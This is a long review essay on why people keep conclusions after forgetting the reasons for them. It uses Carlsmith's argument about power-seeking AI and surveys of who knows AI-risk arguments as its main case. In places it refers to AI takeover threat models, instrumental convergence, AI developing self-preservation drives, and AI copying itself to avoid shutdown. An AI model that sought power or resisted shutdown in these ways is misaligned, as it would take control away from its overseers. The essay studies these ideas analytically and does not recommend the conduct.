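In three experiments, readers had trouble remembering the conclusions they had agreed with, even when each argument was a single sentence. This is unexpected if people forget reasons but remember conclusions. A typical argument was that the United States is right to intervene in other countries' affairs because local events can have catastrophic effects on the whole world. Readers judged whether they agreed with each argument, or whether its reason fitted its claim, and then wrote down the claim or the whole argument.

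Readers recalled the theme, American intervention, better than the main predicate, which expresses the claim about that theme. Someone who had read "is right to intervene" might write "should intervene". Readers had less trouble with the predicates of short narrative statements, so a general tendency to forget verbs does not fully explain the difficulty. Skilled readers recalled claims more accurately than less skilled ones, but both groups had the same problem with predicates.

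The researchers focused on exact wording, and many slips in wording are harmless. For example, few conversations depend on the difference between being right to intervene and being obliged to. Still, in the third experiment, people who recalled predicates accurately were also better at telling sound arguments from badly formed ones, even after the researchers controlled for reading skill. Predicate recall explained about 7% of the variation between people in this ability. Only this one set of experiments supports the finding, and a correlation can't show whether remembering the claim better helped people judge the argument or whether closer attention improved both.

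Most of the meaning of Carlsmith's conclusion is in the predicate. "AI could cause a catastrophe", "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" and "AI is more dangerous than people think" share a theme but require very different evidence. A listener who remembers only the theme can't tell which of them they accepted. A running verdict doesn't help, since a general feeling of alarm fits all three. People who agree with a statement about AI risk a month after hearing the argument may be agreeing with a different conclusion from the one they heard.

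### Confidence before the argument is written

Fisher and Keil (2014), in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, tested whether people know how well they can justify their opinions, which bears on whether people notice when they have forgotten their reasons. They trained 118 American adults online to rate the quality of arguments on a scale from 1 to 7, and analyzed the 95 who learned to use it accurately. Participants rated how well they could justify their position on 20 controversial topics, such as capital punishment and the existence of God. They spent about six seconds on each topic, too little time to put an argument together. They then wrote the best argument they could on four of the topics and rated themselves again.

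After people wrote their arguments, their average self-rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72. Writing did not fully correct their confidence. Independent judges rated a sample of 36 arguments 3.31 on average, while the writers had rated the same ones 4.03. People who cared more about the topics rated themselves higher both before and after writing. The judges did not rate their arguments any higher, though 36 arguments are too few to rule out a small difference.

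Part of the drop in ratings may come from participants rushing. Fisher and Keil were confident that nobody had copied arguments from the internet, partly because online workers try to finish tasks as fast as possible. But people in a hurry also write worse arguments than they could, and may lower their ratings after seeing what they wrote. The first rating would then be less of an overestimate than it looks. The judges' scores don't rule this out, because the judges scored the same rushed arguments.

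The fall was modest, at about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The typical participant went from thinking they could justify their view fairly well to thinking they could do it moderately well. The overestimate appeared in several of Fisher and Keil's experiments, and earlier work from Keil's group found a similar one when people explained how mechanical devices work. People who cared about a topic still rated themselves too highly when the researchers changed the framing of the task. But when the researchers asked people to consider counterarguments first, caring no longer inflated the initial ratings.

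Fisher and Keil did not ask whether their participants had ever known better arguments. Someone who heard a full case for capital punishment ten years ago and forgot it would look the same in this experiment as someone who had never heard one. Both would probably not notice that they lacked an argument until somebody asked for it.

### Beliefs that nobody has challenged

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis (1961) studied beliefs so widely shared that people had hardly ever heard them disputed, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. They thought these beliefs would be easy to shake because people had never needed to defend them. Some participants first read arguments for a belief, and others read weak objections to it with replies. A few days later, all of them read a strong attack on the belief. Those who had read the objections changed their minds less than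 those who had read the supporting arguments or nothing. McGuire compared the objections to a vaccine, and the approach became known as inoculation.

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports a companion experiment with 168 University of Illinois students that separated the effects of reasons and objections more finely. Supporting messages gave two reasons for a belief, while other messages gave two objections with a detailed reply to each. The attack on the belief used either the same objections or new ones. The table gives the average strength of belief, out of 15, for students who read these messages before the attack.

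| What students read | Attack repeated the same objections | Attack used new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | – | 10.54 |
| Answered objections only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Students who read no attack scored 12.44, and those who read an attack with no preparation scored 9.94. Reading only reasons for the belief gave little protection. Reading replies to objections protected students very well against the same objections but not at all against new ones, although some of McGuire's other experiments had found some protection against new objections too. Students who had read both reasons and replies resisted both the same objections and new ones. McGuire thought that people ignore reasons for a belief they take for granted until they meet an objection and see that the belief needs defending.

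Before any attack, the students with reasons alone held their beliefs most strongly, at 13.48, so how firmly people hold an opinion is a poor guide to how well it will withstand attack. The students who gave way had probably not forgotten the reasons, since the messages all came in one two-hour session. Their reasons didn't answer the objection they faced. For example, the fact that annual check-ups catch diseases early doesn't answer the objection that such check-ups would overwhelm the medical system.

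Linked premises are more useful here, because an objection often has to deny one of them. The claim that companies would notice a dangerous AI system and refuse to release it contradicts Carlsmith's premise 3, so a listener who knows that premise can begin to reply. To answer the objection that people would simply switch the system off, the listener needs both premise 5 and Carlsmith's reason for believing it.

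The first direct replication of the original experiment came about sixty years later. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered test of 679 Dutch students on two beliefs, one about the benefits of antibiotics and one about investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the first messages. It lowered belief by 1.40 points out of 15 among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. As in the original experiment, the supporting arguments failed to protect the belief.

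For education, inoculated students kept the belief better than students who had read supporting arguments and those who had read nothing. For antibiotics, they did better than students who had read supporting arguments, but not significantly better than those who had read nothing. Fransen and colleagues suspect that the antibiotics texts, taken from the original study, were out of date.

Inoculation also looks more effective when judged by the average fall in belief than by the beliefs students ended up with. The researchers first measured belief after the protective messages, when inoculated students were already a little less convinced than the others. After the attack, inoculated students averaged 11.51, compared with 10.97 for the supporting-arguments group and 10.91 for the group that had read nothing. Their belief had fallen by one point less than the supporting-arguments group's, but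 they finished only about half a point higher because they had started lower.

Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 people who were not convinced enough of the two beliefs at the start, so the result applies to beliefs that people take for granted. Belief in AI risk is different, because most people have heard someone dismiss it. But among friends or colleagues who all agree that AI is dangerous, or all agree that it isn't, the shared view may be just as poorly defended.

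### Whether remembering helps people resist

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that recall affected how long people resisted a misleading message, although it hardly affected people's opinions in the study of political candidates. In five preregistered experiments, 11,759 participants read a text, played a game or watched a video that warned them about misinformation. The researchers measured their resistance immediately, after about 10 days or after about 30 days.

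In the first experiment, the misinformation was a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. People who saw it without preparation lowered their estimate of how many scientists agree from 84% to 80%. People who had first read the protective message raised theirs from 85% to 92%. The protected group's advantage was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29. The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after 9 days, whereas texts and videos could remain effective for a month.

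In classical inoculation theory, the effect occurs because a threat to a belief motivates people to defend it. Maertens and colleagues measured both this motivation and memory for the content of the protective message, and concluded that memory better predicted how long the effect lasted. In the first experiment, some participants read the message a second time, which improved their memory but not their motivation.

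The second reading is the best evidence that memory causes resistance and is not just a sign of careful readers, but that evidence is weak. After 29 days, people who had read the message twice scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on the memory test than people who had read it once, but they were only about 0.19 standard deviations more resistant to the petition, a difference that was not statistically significant.

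It is also unclear what kind of memory helped. The protective message was about the scientific consensus, and the researchers scored people's estimates of that consensus. Someone who remembered only that scientists agree, which is little more than the conclusion, would do well. To learn whether remembering the reasons helps, researchers would have to test memory for the message's claim separately from memory for its reply to the petition.

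The results for candidates and for climate change are compatible. People can report an opinion from a running verdict without recalling anything else, but answering a counterargument may require remembering some of the content. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that inoculation lasts a week or more, and up to three months or longer with brief reminders. Many people hold their political opinions for much longer than that.

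### Recall and defence in the same people

None of these experiments had the same people recall the steps of an argument after a delay and then defend its conclusion against an objection. Lodge and colleagues measured recall and opinion, but nobody challenged the voters' choices. Fisher and Keil's participants wrote arguments, but not from a text whose premises the researchers could check. In the inoculation experiments, people only reported how strongly they believed something after an attack. People can stay convinced out of stubbornness or change their minds because the attack was good, so their belief alone doesn't show whether they could have answered it.

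Maertens and colleagues came close by testing memory and resistance in the same people. The experiments on one-sentence arguments also came close, by comparing memory for claims with the ability to spot bad reasoning. The puzzle experiments in the previous section asked people to prove the answer they had accepted. Most of those who took it on the experimenters' authority could not, but the participants had no time to forget anything.

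It is therefore unknown how often people who have forgotten Carlsmith's premises could still answer an objection to his conclusion. The studies of voters give no reason to think that forgetting the premises would change these people's opinion of it, and Fisher and Keil's results suggest they would overestimate how well they could defend it.

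## Whether it is reasonable to keep a conclusion without its reasons

People often keep believing a conclusion after they have forgotten why they accepted it, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. Critics say that such people can't answer objections and may no longer know what their own opinion means. Defenders reply that nobody can remember the reasons for everything they know, and that good evidence can justify a belief even after the believer has forgotten the evidence.

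### Mill on dead dogma

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who never discuss a true opinion hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He thought that someone who could not answer the other side had no grounds for preferring their own and should suspend judgement. He also thought that without discussion, people forget what an opinion means as well as why it is true. He described "dead beliefs" that never reach a person's imagination, feelings or understanding. His main example was Christians who professed the New Testament's teachings on poverty and humility but did not live by them.

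A retold conclusion can easily lose its meaning, as when someone repeats that AI could cause a catastrophe but can't say whether they mean a war, an accident or a permanent loss of human power.

Mill's demand that people suspend judgement is too strict as a general rule. Most people would lose a debate with a well-prepared moon-landing denier, but they would be wrong to become agnostic about the landings because they lost. Mill himself exempted mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side, so he mainly had subjects like religion and politics in mind. People disagree about AI risk too, but Mill was most worried about those who had never met the objections. Someone who worked through Carlsmith's argument and the objections a year ago, then forgot both, once had good grounds for their view.

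### Harman and Goldman on forgotten reasons

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people can reasonably keep a belief after forgetting their reasons for it. As Richard Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book, Harman rejected the rule that people should keep track of their original justifications and drop any belief whose justification they have lost. People usually can't remember their justifications, so the rule would make them drop most of what they believe. Harman thought they shouldn't even try to remember, because doing so would fill their minds with information they don't need. He held that people should give up a belief only when they come to think their reasons for it were bad.

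*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes Harman's principle behind this argument, that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". Harman also used it to deny that people ought to believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs. The principle is a good reason not to memorise how one learned the capital of Peru. But Carlsmith's six premises fit in a short paragraph and are hardly trivial to someone who wants to discuss the risk or act on it. Under Harman's principle, people can be excused for forgetting such premises, but they have little reason to forget them.

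Feldman thinks that people who forget their original justification for a belief often acquire a new one, so they need neither drop most of their beliefs nor keep every belief that nobody has discredited. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him lately. By contrast, he thinks a belief that it will be sunny for next Sunday's picnic would be unjustified if he had neither a forecast nor any reason to trust the belief. A conclusion about AI in 2070, kept without its reasons, is more like the belief about the picnic than the one about Cuomo, since nobody will have had a chance to correct it.

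Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that a belief can stay justified even if the person can't give reasons for it. On his theory, a belief is justified if reliable processes produced it, meaning ones that tend to lead to true beliefs. Memory can't make a false belief true, so he requires only that it usually produce true beliefs when the beliefs it starts with are true. If a person's original evidence was compelling and memory has preserved the belief, the belief is still justified, though the person may be "at a loss" when asked to defend it.

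In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz makes the related argument that people whose evidence gets worse over time should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, because dropping them would foreseeably make their beliefs less accurate. Suppose good evidence leads someone to give a claim a 90% chance, and they then forget the evidence. One way to measure their error is to square the gap between their probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Forgetting the evidence does not make the claim less likely, so if the 90% was right, their expected error is 0.09 if they keep it and 0.25 if they go back to 50%.

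Both arguments justify keeping only the conclusion that the evidence originally supported. A person who accepted Carlsmith's 5% estimate and now believes that AI will probably kill everyone can't rely on either argument, because memory or retelling has changed the claim, and the person usually can't tell that it has.

### When people forget a bad source

Goldman's theory also implies that two people with the same belief and the same memories can differ in whether they are justified. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, discuss his example of Sally, who read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy and has forgotten where she read it. Goldman says her belief is still justified, but wouldn't be if she had read it in an unreliable tabloid instead.

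Feldman and Conee disagree about the tabloid version. They hold that justification depends only on what is in a person's mind, and both versions of Sally have the same reasons to trust their memories. They consider a case in which she learned about broccoli from the tabloid and about peas from the *Times*, and has forgotten both sources. She can see no difference between the two beliefs, so it would be unreasonable for her to give up one and keep the other. They conclude that both beliefs are justified, but that she doesn't know that broccoli is healthy, because the tabloid was right only by luck.

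Two people who now say that machines may take over, one because of Carlsmith's report and the other because of a film, could be in much the same position. On Goldman's view, only the first may be justified, while on Feldman and Conee's view both may be, provided they have good reason to think they usually get such beliefs from trustworthy sources. Someone who reads mostly good newspapers can reasonably assume this about their beliefs about vegetables. The assumption is much weaker for AI risk, because people know they have heard about rebellious machines from novelists and film-makers as well as researchers.

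Harman's view has a similar difficulty. He says people should give up a belief if they come to think their reasons for it were bad, but someone who has forgotten those reasons may not recognise news that discredits them. According to the computer scientist Jon Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), Harman took experiments on discredited evidence to show that people don't keep track of the reasons for their beliefs, and so can't tell when new evidence undermines a belief.

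This explanation doesn't fit the firefighter experiment described earlier, because those students could all describe the correction they had just received. According to *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012), people who keep a belief in such cases are irrational even by Harman's standard, since they have learned that their reasons were bad. That is convincing for students who had only the discredited evidence. It is less clearly true of those who had also thought of their own plausible explanation, though the experimenters had warned them that the opposite pattern could be true.

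### Knowing that and understanding why

Goldman and Harman defend people's right to keep believing that something is so. Understanding why it is so takes more, and people lose that understanding when they forget the reasons. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, illustrate the difference with Plato's example of travelling to the Greek city of Larissa. One traveller knows only which road to take, while another also knows that it is the right road because Larissa lies to the north. Both will arrive if nothing goes wrong, but if they lose the road, only the second can carry on by heading north.

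Someone who remembers only Carlsmith's conclusion is like the first traveller. They may know that the risk is about 5%, if Carlsmith was right and their memory is accurate, but they can't evaluate or defend the figure. Mill was mainly concerned with whether people understand their beliefs well enough to do that, while Goldman was explaining what makes a belief justified, so both could be right about the same person.

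### A program that stores its reasons

In 1979, Doyle published a truth maintenance system, a program that stores a larger reasoning system's beliefs with their justifications. It shows step by step what a person who remembers only a conclusion cannot do.

In Doyle's simplified description, each justification has the form (*I*, *O*, *c*). The program accepts belief *c* if it accepts everything on list *I* and nothing on list *O*. Accepted beliefs are "in" and all others are "out". The program need not accept the opposite of a belief that is out. It must also be able to trace every accepted belief back to a starting point without going in a circle.

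Suppose the program accepts each of Carlsmith's premises, P1 to P6, ignoring his probabilities for the moment. It can store the argument for his conclusion *C* as ({P1, P2, P3, P4, P5, P6}, {}, *C*). It can store premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive enough to deploy, as ({}, {*R*}, P3), where *R* is "research has refuted premise 3". The program then accepts premise 3 as long as *R* is out. If it learns that *R* is true, the following happens:

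1. *R* comes in, so the justification for P3 fails. P3 has no other justification and goes out.
2. The justification for *C* needs all six premises, so it fails too, even though the other five premises are still in.
3. If *C* has a separate justification that does not depend on P3, the program keeps *C*. Otherwise, *C* goes out.

A person who remembers only the conclusion has the equivalent of ({}, {}, *C*). P3 is not on either list, so refuting it does not change their belief in *C*. The same is true of probabilities. If premise 3 of Carlsmith's argument turned out to be false, someone who remembered only the 5% figure would still give it, while someone who knew the argument could drop it and keep only something like his small allowance for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

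Doyle shows that the program can also follow Harman's rule, by storing a belief with the justification ({}, {"*C* has been directly challenged"}, *C*). The program then keeps the belief until something challenges it. But it is hard to tell what counts as a challenge without knowing the premises. A person who doesn't know them may not realise that a technical paper on premise 3 matters, and may drop the conclusion when a philosopher shows that computers will never be conscious. The program would keep the conclusion in that case, because none of Carlsmith's premises mentions consciousness.

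| What the believer learns | Program with the stored argument | Person with only the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 is false, and nothing else supports the conclusion | Withdraws the conclusion | Probably keeps it |
| Premise 3 is false, but a separate argument supports the conclusion | Keeps the conclusion | Probably keeps it, without knowing why that is right |
| One of Carlsmith's three reasons for premise 2 is wrong | Keeps premise 2 and the conclusion | May drop the conclusion if they hear that "the argument" has failed |
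| AI will never be conscious | Keeps the conclusion | May drop the conclusion |

The person can therefore drop a sound conclusion over an irrelevant claim or keep one whose premises have failed. A general resolution to be more open-minded or more stubborn won't prevent both mistakes, because being more open-minded will make the first more common and being more stubborn will make the second more common.

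The program also bans circular support, which people retelling an argument can miss. Suppose Anna believes that AI is dangerous only because Ben does, and Ben believes it only because Anna does. The program would accept neither belief. In a large group of friends, the circle can be so long that nobody notices the original reason has disappeared.

### What it costs to keep the reasons

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, whom Doyle quotes, objected that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He thought the effort was rarely worthwhile, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He preferred to rank beliefs by value and, when some must be given up, to start with the less valuable ones.

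Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had never compared how much computation the two approaches need. If no justification has anything on list *O*, the time the program needs for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, so twice as many beliefs could take up to eight times as long. With entries on list *O*, as in the example of premise 3, the worst case grows exponentially. But a ranking that contained the same information about reasons would also need updating whenever the reasons changed, and Doyle argues that this would probably take at least as much computation.

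That comparison is about computers, and Doyle agrees that his program works very differently from people. He adds that people may still want to use such a system if it gets better results. Writing the reasons down is a simple system of this kind. Carlsmith's report stores his six premises, so nobody has to remember them and Harman's worry about clutter doesn't apply. But the report helps only people who remember that it exists and check it when relevant news arrives.

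Gärdenfors may be right that people rarely have to withdraw their justification for an ordinary fact, such as the capital of Peru. They are more likely to have to withdraw their reasons for a forecast about a fast-moving technology. Carlsmith, for example, raised his estimate the year after his report.

### Practices that work without being understood

People successfully use many practices without knowing why they work. O'Madagain and Tomasello mention the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on manioc, a root crop that can be poisonous if cooks prepare it badly. People who had learned the preparation from earlier generations clearly did not understand the reasons for some steps.

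Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi (2019) found that a technology could improve even when the people passing it on did not understand it any better. Participants, arranged in chains, adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person after the first saw some of the previous person's attempts and how fast those wheels had gone, then ran several trials of their own. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's understanding of what made them fast did not improve.

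In some chains, people also wrote down their theories for the next person, but this did not make the wheels improve any faster. Most of the theories dealt with only one of the factors that mattered, and people who received a theory explored fewer possibilities. So reasons are not always worth passing on, at least when they are incomplete and people can test what works.

O'Madagain and Tomasello accept the finding but reply that people need reasons when conditions change. In their invented example, an apprentice learns to wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. She thinks the sinew holds the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting. When she later has no sinew, she uses a copper ring, which holds the tip but lets the shaft split on impact. She already had a reason for the wrapping, so the example shows that she needed the correct one.

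Participants in the experiment by Derex and his colleagues could improve their wheels without a correct theory because each trial showed them how fast a wheel was. They could then keep the better designs and discard the worse ones. No comparable trial exists for the conclusion that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070. If the conclusion is true, the decisive result will come too late to be useful, because Carlsmith's fifth premise describes a permanent loss of power.

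People who retell the conclusion get a different kind of feedback, since they can see whether listeners are interested, frightened or bored. If they keep whatever gets the best reaction, the claim could become more gripping with each retelling, much as the wheels became faster, without becoming more accurate.

Researchers can test parts of the argument before the event. They can study how well developers detect dangerous behaviour in a system before release, which bears on premise 3. If AI systems began to cause very large amounts of damage without taking power from humanity, that would be evidence about premise 4. Such evidence can partly replace feedback on the conclusion, but only if people know the premises or can look them up.

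People can also judge the reasons themselves. O'Madagain and Tomasello describe people choosing a knot for tying up canoes. They ask each canoe owner why they tied theirs as they did and copy the knot with the best explanation, instead of waiting for a storm to show which knots fail. The two researchers call this method free, which is too optimistic, because a convincing reason can still be wrong, as it was for some of the firefighter students. A reason is most useful when people can check at least part of it, as they could here by pulling on the knot.

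### Relying on experts

Most people know that smoking causes cancer without being able to describe the evidence, and they are right to trust the researchers who can. Someone who accepts a conclusion about AI on an expert's word can defend doing so in the same way, but only if they remember who the expert was.

In Doyle's notation, such a person could store the belief that the risk is about 5% as ({"Carlsmith estimates about 5%", "Carlsmith is reliable on this"}, {"Carlsmith has changed his estimate"}, "The risk is about 5%"). They don't need any of the six premises, and they would have known to drop the old figure when Carlsmith revised his estimate in 2022. Someone who had forgotten where the 5% came from would have kept it. A source is much easier to remember than six premises, but it can also get lost in retelling, as the experimenters' authority did in the Linda puzzle experiments.

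The expert must also be reliable on the question at hand. Listeners can check a meteorologist's forecasts against the weather every day, but nobody has a record of predicting existential catastrophes from AI. Someone may have a good record on related questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, which is some reason to trust their judgement. The argument also crosses several fields. An engineer who trains AI systems may be a good guide to premise 3, on how hard it is to make them safe, but has no special authority on premise 6, on whether a loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe.

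Mill considered the reply that ordinary people can leave difficult objections to experts. He answered that the experts must then hear the objections, and the objectors must have a chance to show that the experts' answers are unsatisfactory. A listener who can't judge the arguments can still check this condition by finding out whether informed critics have responded in public and whether the expert has replied. Carlsmith's report has at least received public responses, since Nate Soares and others published comments on it.

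Agreement among experts is reassuring only if they reached their conclusions separately. If ten researchers all believe the risk is about 5% because they read Carlsmith's report, their agreement adds little to his own judgement, though it would add much more if each of them had checked the premises. A survey that collects only probabilities can't distinguish these cases.

When experts disagree, a listener can't choose between their conclusions by trust alone. Someone who knows only Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% might average them to 41%, which neither man's premises support. Someone who also knows the premises can see where they differ most and look for evidence on that point.

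## What surveys show about who knows the AI risk arguments

Pollsters regularly ask people whether AI might destroy humanity, but hardly ever ask whether they know an argument that it would. So someone who can state all six of Carlsmith's premises can give the same answer as someone who has only seen a film about killer robots.

### Polls that stop at the conclusion

In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of these adults, 52% said they were more concerned and 9% said they were more excited. The question measures mood, since a person who fears for their job counts the same as one who fears extinction.

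Other pollsters ask about the catastrophe itself. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. This looks like what Mill called a dead belief, although voters who thought extinction was centuries away, or that nobody could prevent it, would answer the same way.

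Surveys of experts can have the same gap. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. One participant, Tim van Erven, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey raised extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern. That is important to know, but the median doesn't show the researchers' reasons for their estimates.

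### Three explanations for missing steps

People who can't state an AI risk argument may have forgotten its steps, heard it from someone who left them out, or picked up the conclusion from a source that never included them, such as a film. People who reject the conclusion may know the steps and think one of them is false.

| Explanation | What people should be able to say | How they should react to the full argument |
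|---|---|---|
| Steps lost in retelling | Readers of the original give the steps, and people further from it give fewer. The same person gives fewer as time passes. | People who once knew the argument recognise it and change their minds little. |
| Steps never received | People give the conclusion, with reasons from films or general impressions. | It is new to them, so they are the most likely to change their minds. |
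| Steps known but rejected | People give the argument and say which step they think is wrong. | They change their minds little. |

A single survey can identify people who know the steps and reject them, because they can say what they are rejecting. It can't easily separate the other two explanations, because the last person in a retelling chain never received the steps either. To separate them, a researcher would have to trace where people got the conclusion or test the same people twice.

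### What AI experts know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the survey that comes closest to measuring knowledge of the arguments' steps. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Others were PhD students or Field's LinkedIn contacts, and most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

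Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| AI safety term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI systems, and checking their work, as they surpass humans | 58% | 23% |
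| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals call for the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the most relevant of these, because it explains why a system that nobody designed to want power might seek it anyway. Carlsmith's argument depends on that possibility. The paper's abstract reports that 21% of experts had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and about another 16% knew it a little.

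Experts are often unfamiliar with specialised terms from their own field. More than 40% of the same experts had at most heard of Markov random fields, a topic in machine-learning textbooks.

Experts who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference was larger on a more specific question: 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

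Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation. The figures also include the safety researchers, who knew the terms far better. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, compared with 3.27 for academics. There were at most ten of them, but a group that extreme can produce much of a weak correlation by itself.

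Someone can also have the idea without knowing the term. Of the experts surveyed, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% knew no more than the term's name, at least 14% must have been in both groups, if the same people answered both questions. An expert may also recognise the term but be unable to explain it, especially as people tend to overestimate how well they can justify their views.

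Since 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, similar arithmetic shows that at least 40% agreed while knowing at most the name of instrumental convergence. But agreement with such a general statement can mean little. 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

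The survey results would look the same whether many experts had never encountered the steps of the argument or had heard a version from a colleague that left out instrumental convergence. They don't show that experts forgot this step, since a researcher who never came across it can't have forgotten it.

### Reasons in people's own words

Open questions reveal more than ratings of terms. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey in which Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, using wording from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Respondents briefly explained their answers, and the researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, placing some under several headings. The last column compares each reason with Carlsmith's argument.

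| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Bearing on Carlsmith's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | None, since it concerns priorities |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Denies the conclusion without naming a faulty step |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Consistent with all six, unless the danger lies beyond 2070 |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | Denies premise 3 or premise 5 |
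| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None, though the benefits are part of the incentive in premise 2 |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | Denies premise 1 if the point is ability, but not if it is emotion or consciousness |

Most of these sceptics did not identify a step they thought was wrong. Many gave only a conclusion of their own, that AI won't cause human extinction. One admitted they didn't fully understand AI and asked why nobody could just shut off the computer. That person had apparently never heard a reply to that question, such as Carlsmith's.

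People who agreed with the statement may have done no better. The researchers did not sort these people's answers, but noted that many simply repeated that AI was a risk, as in "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously". Brief explanations are also a poor test of what either side knows, because people who know more may still give the simplest adequate answer. The statement was about priorities, so "other problems matter more" was a good reason to reject it.

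People who worry about AI often have something other than an AI takeover in mind. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked for their main reason, 27% of this group said that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, and 18% mentioned its effect on accurate information. Only 17%, or about a tenth of all adults, gave a reason related to control. One man in that 17% was concerned that society would regulate AI too slowly, which is a different concern from AI systems taking power.

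Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a notable share of open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. We would expect such answers from people who never heard the steps of the argument, but people who know the argument may also use a film as shorthand for it.

Survey questions can themselves give respondents the conclusion. Rethink Priorities cites an earlier survey in which people listed possible causes of human extinction unprompted, and only about 7% of Americans included AI. In another Rethink Priorities survey, 59% agreed with the CAIS statement when shown it. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but many people who agree that AI could cause extinction evidently don't think of it until somebody suggests it.

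AI researchers seldom name extinction as their greatest worry either. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,718 answers from 2024 to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 11% named malicious use, 4.0% alignment and control, and 3.4% existential risk. The paper presents this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. But a researcher who accepts Carlsmith's 5% could reasonably worry more about fraud or unemployment, which are far more likely. The paper's example of an answer about existential risk, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", contains no reasons, though the question didn't ask for any.

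### Sceptics who can state the argument

The best evidence that people can know the steps and reject them comes from a two-month project in 2023. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts read background material and argued online and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

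Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments does not explain the gap. They also agreed about the start of the argument. The median probability that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. The groups disagreed about later steps, such as how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction and how well society would respond. The sceptics could also say what would change their minds, such as a demonstration that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. They could therefore evaluate the conclusion they rejected, and few of the one-line answers in the public surveys show that ability.

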